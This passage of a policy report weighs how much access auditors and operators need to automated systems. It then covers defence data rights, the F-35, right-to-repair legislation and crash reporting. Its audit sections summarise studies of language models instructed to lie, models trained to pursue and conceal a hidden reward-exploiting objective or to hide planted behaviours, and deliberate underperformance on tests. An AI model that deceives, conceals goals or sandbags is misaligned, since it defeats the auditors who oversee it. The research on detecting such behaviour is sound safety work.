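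Cen and Alur wanted auditors to have at least black-box access. They pointed out that the results of black-box tests clearly describe the system itself, that the same test works on many different systems, and that auditors can repeat it cheaply after each update. They would grant further access when an audit's statistical test needs evidence that outputs alone cannot supply.

These positions are compatible, since both allow that some audits need more than outputs. But both papers relied mainly on arguments about what each kind of access makes possible, and neither measured how much each additional level of access improves an audit. A regulator reading them in 2024 could not have known whether one more level was worth a dispute with a vendor.

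### Three audits with adjustable access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varying the auditor's access, data and computing power together.

The auditor in each simulation was a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final output. The next level added the model's raw scores or word probabilities. Each further level added the activations of one more hidden layer (a stage between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had, and computing power by the size of the probe.

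For the fairness audit, the researchers trained 1,650 small models to sort cases into two classes. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

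Basic statistics would predict that an auditor with enough outputs has little to gain from a model's hidden layers when measuring the gap in approval rates between two groups, because the gap is a property of the outputs. Suppose the model approves about half of each group. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will typically misestimate the gap by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 percentage point.

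The second audit looked for cheating by vendors that answer a different question from the one the auditor asked. For example, when asked about a rejected applicant, a lender might report its model's answer for a similar applicant who was approved. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 classifiers. For each query, they found the most similar case that the model had decided the other way with about the same strength, and used the model's response to that case instead.

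They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

When the probe saw only the final prediction, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone contains no details of the case that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. The early layer probably helped because it still held details of the original case that later layers had discarded. Extra queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe could see more than the prediction.

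Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who saw every layer often missed falsified answers. In this simulation, the vendor ran the model and reported the values. A vendor prepared to falsify answers might also falsify the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder. An auditor with a copy of the model could repeat the query and compare the answers, without any probe. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues favour would address such falsification while keeping the model secret, but only if the vendor built them in.

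### Detecting lies

The third audit used four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

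| What the auditor had | AUROC | Lies caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 0.90 | 57% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 90% |
| Most data and full access, unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 | 15% |

The last column shows the detection rate each score would imply if the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies formed bell curves of equal width. These rates are rough estimates.

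Access to one hidden layer raised the score slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts did. The first layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A vendor could therefore give an auditor the values from a single layer and withhold the rest with very little loss to the auditor on this task. But in the search for falsified answers, the same offer would have denied the auditor the useful layer nearest the input. Making the probe about 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score.

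The probe's results also varied by model. With only the text of the replies, it scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers only with Mistral's model. A regulator that set access rules after testing one vendor's model could demand too much or too little access from another vendor.

The probes performed much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose, or claiming the opposite of its usual description of itself. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On one unfamiliar kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data usually made results on the unfamiliar kinds slightly worse, and for some of them so did more access.

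Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. If so, the high scores for hidden layers overstate what an auditor would gain, because a deployed model may mislead people without having been told to. Auditors of real products rarely know in advance what kind of dishonesty to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to how well they would do than 0.98.

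False alarms would be a problem even at 0.98. Suppose one reply in a hundred is a lie, and the probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, and somebody would still have to check all 585 by other means.

The results support the idea, which Cen and colleagues put to the courts, that one resource can sometimes replace another. A vendor that refuses to reveal its model's internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. More queries would not help an auditor who is looking for falsified answers and can see only final predictions. However, the classifiers were tiny and worked on artificial data, and a better probe might achieve more with the same access, so the figures should not be used to calculate how much of one resource would replace another in commercial systems.

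### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors often do not know what they are looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, roughly to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal it. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

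Four teams and one model are too few to measure the value of access. The comparison also varies access to the weights and the training data together, so the successful team might have managed with only one of them. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each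 set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many variations | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal values meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

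The three best tools were all black-box. For each, a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts and gave the investigator all the replies. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have given the model raw text to continue, it never did.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the success rate was three or four percentage points lower than with ordinary chat. The tool meant to make models honest often made them admit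 to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

This weakens the claim that auditors always do better with more access, but it does not show that ordinary outside testing is enough. The best black-box tools need more control over the input than a normal chat window offers, so the vendor would have to agree to provide that control. The most successful tool also suited the experiment, because models trained on documents about their own flaws tend to reveal those flaws when asked to continue a document. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

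The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might make better use of internal data. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and an AI vendor has a commercial interest in audits that leave its models closed. But the researchers released the models and test software, so others can check the results.

The successful team in the 2025 game had the training data, but none of the investigator's tools provided it. That difference might explain why inside access looked more valuable in the game, though human teams and an AI investigator differ in many other ways. If it does, auditors should ask for records of how a vendor built its model at least as firmly as they ask for the weights. Casper and colleagues had made a similar case for outside-the-box access, which a vendor can often grant without giving anyone a working copy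 of its product.

### Drone operators and explanations

An operator has a different job from an auditor and often has only seconds to do it. Researchers on human behaviour call a display transparent if it shows people what an automated system is doing, why, and what the system predicts will happen next. Most of their experiments test whether such a display helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

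van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 of these experiments, about half of them on military tasks. Most pointed towards a benefit, and only two found that the extra information increased mental workload. But the results varied by task and by the design of the display, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people with no expertise in the job.

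A set of drone experiments at the University of Western Australia separates the two decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection, and to allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender advised them, and its advice was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

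For half of the missions, students saw only how the Recommender had ranked the criteria by importance. For the rest, they also saw which vehicle it rated best on each criterion and how it had adjusted the scores for conditions along the route. Students could see its mistakes on this fuller display. If it had failed to account for rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart of its calculations.

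| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Students accepted good advice more often with the fuller display. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.57 for students who also saw a confidence rating and 0.70 for those who did not. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The display made no detectable difference to how often students rejected bad advice. Over 100 missions, students with the fuller display would have accepted about four more good recommendations and still followed about seven bad ones.

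The students also decided faster when they had more to read, which suggests that many of them took reassurance from the charts without checking them against the map. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller information made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

About half of the students saw a confidence rating with each piece of the Recommender's advice. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the ratings were accurate. Overall, the ratings did not improve decisions. Students followed high-confidence advice more readily, which helped when it was right, but they rejected only 64% of bad advice with a high rating, compared with 74% of bad advice with a lower rating.

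*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tests an argument a vendor might make, that operators will use explanations properly if they can choose when to see them. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, having the choice did not make decisions more accurate, and in the first experiment it increased workload. The students asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly the ones they expected to be difficult, and 33 of the 161 never asked for it.

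The fuller display also did less in these experiments. In the first one, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% (an effect size of 0.43), but the students were agreeing more often without getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When the researchers pooled these results with their earlier drone experiments, fuller displays still improved accuracy overall. In several of those experiments, people got no better at rejecting bad advice, so much of the gain probably comes from people trusting good advice.

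This matters for overrides because operators usually need to override a system when it is wrong. If a vendor explained its system's control logic much better, operators could complete more missions correctly without catching more of the system's errors.

### Ships and control rooms

An experiment on ship navigation is a partial exception. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to avoid collisions while steering a simulated ship with help from an imperfect program. The rules of the road at sea generally favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but the program sometimes recommended turning left. In an earlier experiment, students followed correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. The new group, who knew that the program took the rules into account, followed such advice 61% of the time. They also followed wrong advice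 less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%.

An operator's employer would hope for that pattern, and it came from a short explanation before the task. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because Pharmer and colleagues compared their students with a group from an earlier study, which used a version of the program that ignored the rules. Each student also saw only four incorrect turn recommendations.

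In a second experiment with 56 students, half saw a percentage showing the program's confidence in each recommendation. Students who saw the percentages followed the program's advice 75% of the time, and the others followed it 72% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages may have been too uninformative to help. On the hardest problems, the program was wrong 41% of the time but showed confidence of 65% to 69%. It was never wrong on the easiest problems, where it showed confidence of 75% to 80%.

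Some maritime researchers have recruited professionals. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, asked four experienced officers to either approve a proposed manoeuvre or take control.

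Jose and colleagues' display explained each proposal by comparing it with an alternative. The planning software gives every possible course penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules, leaving the planned route and so on, and picks the course with the lowest total. Suppose turning right gets 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the route, while staying on course gets 9 and 0. The software chooses the turn because its total is 5 rather than 9. The display then reports the item on which the turn compares best with staying on course, here collision risk, in words a navigator would use, such as how much further apart the ships will pass.

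The officers found that these comparisons helped them understand the system's aims, especially when several ships were involved, but the extra information could increase their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain situations. The drone experiments give some reason for caution about showing them on demand, since students who could ask for explanations often did not, and were no more accurate when they had the choice.

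The method is also biased toward the system's choice, because it mentions only points on which the proposed course beats the alternative. In the example above, the officer would not hear about the drawback of leaving the route. The explanation also relies on the same sensor readings as the choice. The simulated system had the exact positions of the other ships, but a real one that had a ship's position wrong would produce a confident explanation for the wrong turn.

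Professional operators in nuclear control rooms gained more from transparency, though only with some kinds of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments for *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In two of them, automation controlled individual plant components, and displays showed its activity next to the relevant component. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, operators responded faster to problems and reported less mental workload. They understood the situation better when messages gave the reason equipment had failed, but not when messages only identified what had failed.

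In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting up the plant, and separate screens listed its activities. The benefits disappeared, and the review reports that operators noticed fewer abnormal readings than they did without the screens. The operators may have watched the new screens and so watched the plant less. But the kind of automation and the location of the information changed together, so the experiments cannot show which change mattered.

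### Applying the results to vendor secrecy

The researchers in these experiments decided what each participant would see. They did not vary intellectual property law, and no vendor was protecting information. The results can therefore suggest what an auditor or operator would do with more information, but not how much more a vendor would release if the law changed.

Even the fullest drone display contained no source code, which is what vendors guard most closely. It showed which conditions the program had taken into account and the scores it had calculated, much as Jose and colleagues' display showed the distance at which ships would pass. Building such a display requires access to the internal scores, so the vendor would usually have to do it.

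By contrast, some audits went much better when the auditor could see values that no operator would have time to read. A disclosure law that treats "transparency" as a single thing could therefore help one group without helping the other.

The operator experiments also leave out the situation in which secrecy is most likely to block an override, when operators don't know the system exists. The first 737 MAX crews did not know about MCAS. In the drone experiments, even students with the basic display had received detailed training, knew that the Recommender could be wrong, and could reject its advice by pressing a button. The results show only a small benefit from giving more detail to people who already know the basics. A one-paragraph description would probably matter far more to people who know nothing about the system, but the experiments did not test this.

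A fairer test would hide a function from some trained operators, describe it briefly to others, and then make it fail without warning. Failures would also have to be rare. The Recommender was wrong on 20% or 25% of missions, far more often than regulators would accept from an airliner. As van de Merwe and colleagues note, supervisors become less likely to notice a problem as automation becomes more reliable. Students who missed more than a quarter of the errors when they expected them would probably miss more after years without seeing one.

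## Procurement records of what equipment owners are denied

Outside the laboratory, what operators can find out about a system depends largely on what their employer bought with it. The US military's purchases are well documented because government auditors examine them and Congress argues about them every year. Most of that record concerns repair, where a mechanic may lack the vendor's drawing of a broken part. A commander trying to find out why a drone turned back may also lack data that the vendor holds, but a parts drawing would not explain the drone's behavior.

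### Three grades of data rights

US defence contracts generally give the government one of three grades of rights in the technical data and software that a vendor delivers.

| Grade | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Use the material, change it and give it to anyone for any purpose |
| Government-purpose | Both | Use it, and give it to other companies for government work but not for commercial work |
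| Limited (for technical data) or restricted (for software) | The vendor | Use it internally, and show it to outsiders only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |

Suppose the Army buys a robotic truck and the vendor delivers the code for its route planner. With unlimited rights, the Army could publish the code. With government-purpose rights, it could hire a rival company to fix the planner, but the rival could not use the code in a truck for farmers. With restricted rights, the Army's own programmers could change the planner, but a rival normally could not see the code. If the truck is an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard licence usually applies, and the Army may never receive the code.

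A single weapon can combine all of these arrangements, because the parties settle the rights to each part separately. The Lexington Institute, a think tank whose funders include defence contractors, reports in its article *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* (2026) that the Pentagon's handbook calls the result "Swiss cheese".

ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* that the military already has the rights it needs, including unlimited rights in most operating and maintenance data. POGO, a group that monitors government waste, says in its *Fact Sheet* that the Pentagon often lacks the rights to operate or maintain major weapons it has bought. Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the right to use data with having it, since a right to use a manual does not oblige the vendor to deliver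 it.

### What auditors found

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Navy did not have enough of the manufacturers' technical data to maintain many systems on its Littoral Combat Ships, a class of small warships. Contractors had to travel overseas to do some of the work.

Missing data is not always the main reason that equipment stands idle. A GAO study of the Army's ground combat vehicles, cited by the Lexington Institute, found that parts shortages reduced readiness more than any other factor. For the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, they accounted for 70% of the shortfall. But missing data can itself cause a shortage, since an army without the drawings will struggle to get a second factory to make the part, so the 70% figure does not show that intellectual property matters little.

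CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* describes an example from a 2025 speech by Army Secretary Dan Driscoll. The vendor charged $14,000 for a replacement fin on a Black Hawk helicopter's external fuel tank. In 43 days, Driscoll's staff scanned the fin, worked out its design and printed a prototype for $3,000. That figure may not include the cost of testing the part for flight. The example also has limited relevance to software, because a scanner cannot recover a control program from a locked computer.

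The military also loses track of data it has already paid for, a problem that changing vendors' rights would not fix. According to the Lexington Institute, the Pentagon has no central electronic store for this data, and different services have bought the same intellectual property twice. In September 2025 the GAO found that the Pentagon had not comprehensively collected lessons from its disputes over intellectual property.

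### The F-35

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter for three US services and many foreign air forces. In September 2023 the GAO reported that F-35s in the US fleet could fly at least one of their assigned missions only about 55% of the time, far below the target. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, partly because the Pentagon was behind schedule in setting up its own repair depots. Mechanics at air bases also lacked technical data and training.

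Much of this goes back to the original deal. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, blamed an early decision to let the winning contractor support the aircraft throughout its life, which he said had given Lockheed a perpetual monopoly. If so, Lockheed could keep the data without breaking any promise, because the government had not bought it.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2025 defence bill would have required a report on how Lockheed's ownership of the F-35's data rights affected the aircraft. According to Defense Daily's *Top Democrat on HASC Readiness Panel Adds F-35 Data Rights Report Requirement*, the committee was worried about maintaining an aircraft with commercially owned intellectual property and closed software. The committee's 2027 bill would make the Secretary of Defense produce a plan to carry out the GAO's recommendations on F-35 technical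 data.

Foreign operators of the F-35 depend on others for threat data as well as repairs. The aircraft identifies threats by comparing what its sensors detect with mission data files, which need updating as other countries change their radars. Specialists prepare these files at laboratories in the United States, including one in Florida that Britain and Australia share. An air force that lost access to the updates could keep flying its F-35s, but they would gradually become worse at recognising threats. Israel negotiated unusual independence and fits some of its own electronic systems.

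In March 2025, after politicians in several European countries asked whether Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, the Pentagon's F-35 office said that the aircraft had no "kill switch". Outsiders cannot easily check that statement without access to the software. But a country that depends on the US for updates and spare parts is vulnerable even if the statement is true.

Commercial secrecy explains only part of this dependence. The US government also restricts F-35 software to protect military secrets and to control what its allies can do with the aircraft. Foreign air forces would still need US permission to see most of the code even if Lockheed gave up all its trade secrets.

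### From repair to autonomous behaviour

Suppose an army drone keeps turning back halfway through its missions. A technician with the vendor's diagnostic tool might find a faulty compass and replace it. If every part works, the army unit needs to know which conditions make the software turn the drone back, and needs the flight logs to see which of them occurred. The cause might be a cautious battery limit. To change it, the unit would need a password for the setting or, if the limit is part of the program, the source code and a way to test the new version.

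The repair record is useful evidence of how buyers end up in this position. They sign contracts that do not order the data, and they discover the gap when they can no longer easily switch vendors. This process is the same whether the missing item is a drawing or a functional description. The record is much weaker evidence of how often operators fail to understand or override autonomous systems, because neither the Navy's ships nor the F-35's repair backlog involves a machine doing something its crew could not explain.

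Missing technical information is also easier to work around when repairing a system than when predicting its behavior. A mechanic can replace a sealed unit without knowing what is inside, and an army without drawings of a part can sometimes scan it. But commanders who do not know when a drone will turn back can only find out by flying it, and they may never encounter the rarest conditions.

The Air Force is trying another approach with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded two contracts for the aircraft and six separate ones for the software that controls their missions. According to the Lexington Institute, a standard interface lets the Air Force install mission software from another company without changing the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely.

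A buyer that can replace a vendor's entire control logic has a remedy when the vendor will not explain or correct it. This option also weakens the vendor's bargaining position, which may make disclosure easier to negotiate. But the new program may be just as secret as the old one. Replacement also requires testing and retraining, so it does not help someone who has to decide within seconds whether to override a drone. The Lexington Institute concludes that the Air Force need not worry about depending on one vendor, but that conclusion is premature because the contracts were awarded only this year.

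### The provisions dropped in 2025

The US military's demand for more data is known as the "right to repair". Congress took it up in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. For the 2026 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that all future contracts include the data, tools and software for operation, maintenance, installation and training. The House committee's version required vendors to give the Pentagon "fair and reasonable" access to repair tools and information.

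Both chambers passed versions of the right-to-repair reform and the White House backed it, Fox News reported, but negotiators removed the central requirement from the final text. Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* described the result similarly. The president signed the NDAA on December 18, 2025.

Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes Section 805 of the act as the compromise. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the section requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its technical data for major weapons. The Pentagon must then compare what it holds with what its contracts require and identify gaps that hinder maintenance. It must raise the matter with the vendor if the vendor failed to deliver something it owed, and ask the vendor for options if the contract never required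 the item.

The Pentagon must also consider escrow, in which a third party holds the material and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow protects a buyer if a vendor goes out of business. It is less useful in an emergency, unless the agreement allows release within hours and the buyer has staff who can use the material.

Section 805 covers data needed for major overhauls and for repairs that the military must be able to do itself. It would probably not cover an explanation of why a drone turned back, unless a repair depot needed the explanation to do its job.

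### The 2027 bills

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted a much stronger rule by voice vote. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* reports that Democrat Maggie Goodlander and Republican Pat Harrigan proposed it together. Under their amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the government would get government-purpose rights in all technical data, software and software documentation delivered under a defence contract. A contractor that wanted tighter restrictions would have to prove its entitlement by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not".

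A vendor might develop the robotic truck's route planner with its own money and later improve it under an Army contract. Under the amendment, the vendor would need records that showed which parts it had paid for. If its records didn't show this clearly, the Army could give the whole planner to a rival for government work.

The Senate committee's bill had a similar default, which applied to contracts for "noncommercial products", according to Defense Daily. *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026), from the Intellectual Property Owners Association, adds that the bill would penalise contractors for falsely claiming restrictions and let the military hire other companies for repairs in wartime.

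Unlike Section 805, the House default would cover more than repair data. If a contract required the vendor to deliver a description of how a drone chooses its route, the Army could share that description with an outside safety expert working for the government. But the default would cover only what the vendor delivers. It would not itself require a vendor to supply source code or model weights, so procurement officers would still need to ask for them.

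The Senate bill addresses autonomous behaviour separately from repair. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary, it would write into law the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI, with standards for human judgment and testing and a central store of incident reports. These measures could do more for oversight than the repair provisions, since incident reports record what systems did in use.

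The full House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, which still needed final votes and the president's signature. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps the section on F-35 technical data and extends it to the use of incentive fees in contracts. It also includes a framework for making small drones work together, whereas the House committee had proposed standards for a common operating system. The committees' default-rights rules indicate what legislators wanted in the summer, but they are not law. In the 2025 negotiations, negotiators dropped provisions that had support in both chambers.

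### Industry's objections

Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, said the amendment would make companies choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon, and that many would protect their property. Rob Wittman, another Republican, said the amendment would give the government "carte blanche" and that nothing would stop the government from passing a contractor's designs to a third party. The National Association of Manufacturers and more than two dozen allied groups also opposed it.

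Harrigan replied that the amendment exempted commercial items and would not seize anyone's patents, copyrights or trade secrets. In a letter that IPO (2026) published in September, industry associations said the House and Senate defaults would apply even to technology developed commercially or with private money. They also argued that Congress should first see whether Section 805 worked, and pointed to the House bill's plans for a mediation body and an intellectual property ombudsman.

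The associations have a point about private money, since a vendor can pay for all of the development of a noncommercial product, such as a combat drone. Government-purpose rights would stop rivals from using the drone's code in commercial products, but that protection is worth little to a vendor that sells only to armed forces. A company that sells the same navigation software to farmers and the Army would keep more of its market.

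Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reports that some intellectual property scholars think the right-to-repair provisions would protect patents and trade secrets while strengthening defence. The vendor would keep ownership, but a trade secret is worth less once a competitor can lawfully access it for government contracts.

Vendors also earn income from repairs. In *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, Jovovic (2026) writes that industry fears losing revenue as well as control of its intellectual property. The two fears call for different responses. If a vendor needs repair income to recover its development costs, the buyer could pay more for the weapon upfront and get the data with it.

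ITIF supports its warning about lost suppliers with a 2025 survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. In that survey, 37% of private-sector respondents said their companies had left certain technologies out of defence bids because of intellectual property concerns, up nine percentage points in a year. Some 36% said their companies had chosen not to bid on some contracts for the same reason, though the two groups may overlap. ITIF gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, and companies worried about the issue may have been more likely to answer. The figures also do not show whether the withheld technologies mattered to the military or whether another company offered something as good.

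That survey asked sellers, and the buyers' case in Congress relied heavily on testimony from senior officials such as Driscoll. Neither shows how often a mechanic or drone operator lacks information. A better survey would randomly sample maintainers, operators and procurement officers and ask about specific recent failures. It should record whether the missing item was a part, a manual, a password or an explanation, and whether anyone had tried to buy it.

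ITIF quotes the trade group's warning that making an aileron, a control surface on a wing, outside a tightly controlled environment could endanger the pilot. Newag made a similar argument about Polish trains. Safety is a good reason to require qualified staff and testing before anyone changes a part or a program, but it does not justify withholding a description of what the program does. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House committee, argued that troops could die waiting for a contractor's permission to fix equipment.

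ITIF would prefer the military to pay for access to a vendor's technical library each time it needs something. That could work well for a planned overhaul, but a unit that had lost its communications or was in a dispute with the vendor could not rely on it.

### Deere's tractors

Farmers have had a similar dispute with Deere & Company, the largest US maker of tractors. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and two states sued the company, and more states joined later. They alleged that Deere gave its fully functional repair software only to authorised dealers, so farmers had to use those dealers for some repairs. Deere denied breaking the law.

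The FTC and five states settled with Deere in July 2026, so no court decided whether withholding the software was illegal. Karl Bode (2026), in *FTC Strikes Settlement With John Deere On ‘Right To Repair’*, welcomes the settlement as a response to what he calls longstanding abuses, though he is otherwise very critical of the agency.

The share of farm machines covered by voluntary repair agreements is weak evidence of what their owners can actually repair. The Lexington Institute offers farming as an example of repair access working without legislation, citing the American Farm Bureau's figure that such agreements cover 75% of the farm machinery sold in the US. Deere signed its agreement in January 2023, and two years later the FTC sued the company over repair restrictions.

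The Deere case concerned competition in the repair market, so it has little bearing on understanding autonomous machines. Deere sells tractors that can work a field with nobody in the cab, and a farmer with the full dealer software might clear a fault code on one and still not know why it stopped in front of a shadow.

### Locked blocks in industrial controllers

Factories and power stations run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Engineers often program them in ladder logic, a visual language that resembles an electrical diagram. Many controllers let the programmer lock individual blocks of the program, so the owner can see a block's inputs and outputs but not its logic.

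In *Has anyone encountered PROPRIETARY LADDER LOGIC?*, a post on an engineers' forum, Popplewell wrote that his company had paid millions of dollars for custom chemical processing equipment. The fabricator provided wiring diagrams but refused to hand over the control logic, even though part of the process was the company's own patented method, which the company had taught the fabricator to control. Popplewell wanted to know whether it was safe to start the plant without understanding the code, which he did not want to own.

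One engineer replied that he started his car every morning without knowing how its engine management worked. Popplewell answered that a mass-produced car has to meet many government safety rules, while his equipment was one of a kind. Mass production matters because thousands of other drivers have already tested the car's software in ordinary use.

A retired engineer who had worked for a supplier of power plant controls said that customers could see most of the supplier's control logic. The company locked some parts of the turbine controls but described them well enough for customers to understand how they worked, though customers might have had to search for the description. If the description is accurate, this gives operators most of what they need and lets the vendor keep its secret. An owner who needs to check the description against the program, or a regulator who must approve a nuclear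 instrument, may need more. The published method for New York's DNA program, for example, left out a step.

Other replies explained why vendors lock their code. One contributor had seen buyers take a fabricator's information to cheaper foreign competitors. Another wrote that New Zealand law required designers to supply the information needed to install, operate and decommission equipment safely, which would protect an owner whose contract did not require it. The thread contains only a few volunteers' accounts of their own experience, so it cannot show how common locked logic is or how often it causes accidents.

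Several of the engineers told Popplewell that the contract should have settled the matter. One, who had supplied Britain's Ministry of Defence, said his company used to check whether a customer's request for bids asked for software the customer could modify or maintain. If it didn't, the company did not offer such software, and the customer paid more for support after signing.

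## Disclosure rules and the reports they produce

A buyer that forgot to order a vendor's documents has little leverage after signing, but a law can require disclosure regardless of the contract. The usefulness of disclosure depends on who receives the information. Operators need to know what a system does and how to stop it, while regulators need enough detail to find defects and order changes. The public, including researchers, journalists and injured people, needs enough to check on both the vendor and the regulator. Under US crash reporting for automated vehicles, one recipient can learn a lot while the others learn very little.

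### The Standing General Order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

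A crash is covered if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company has five days to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needed towing, and companies report most lesser crashes monthly. The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story or a lawsuit and the company has not verified the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

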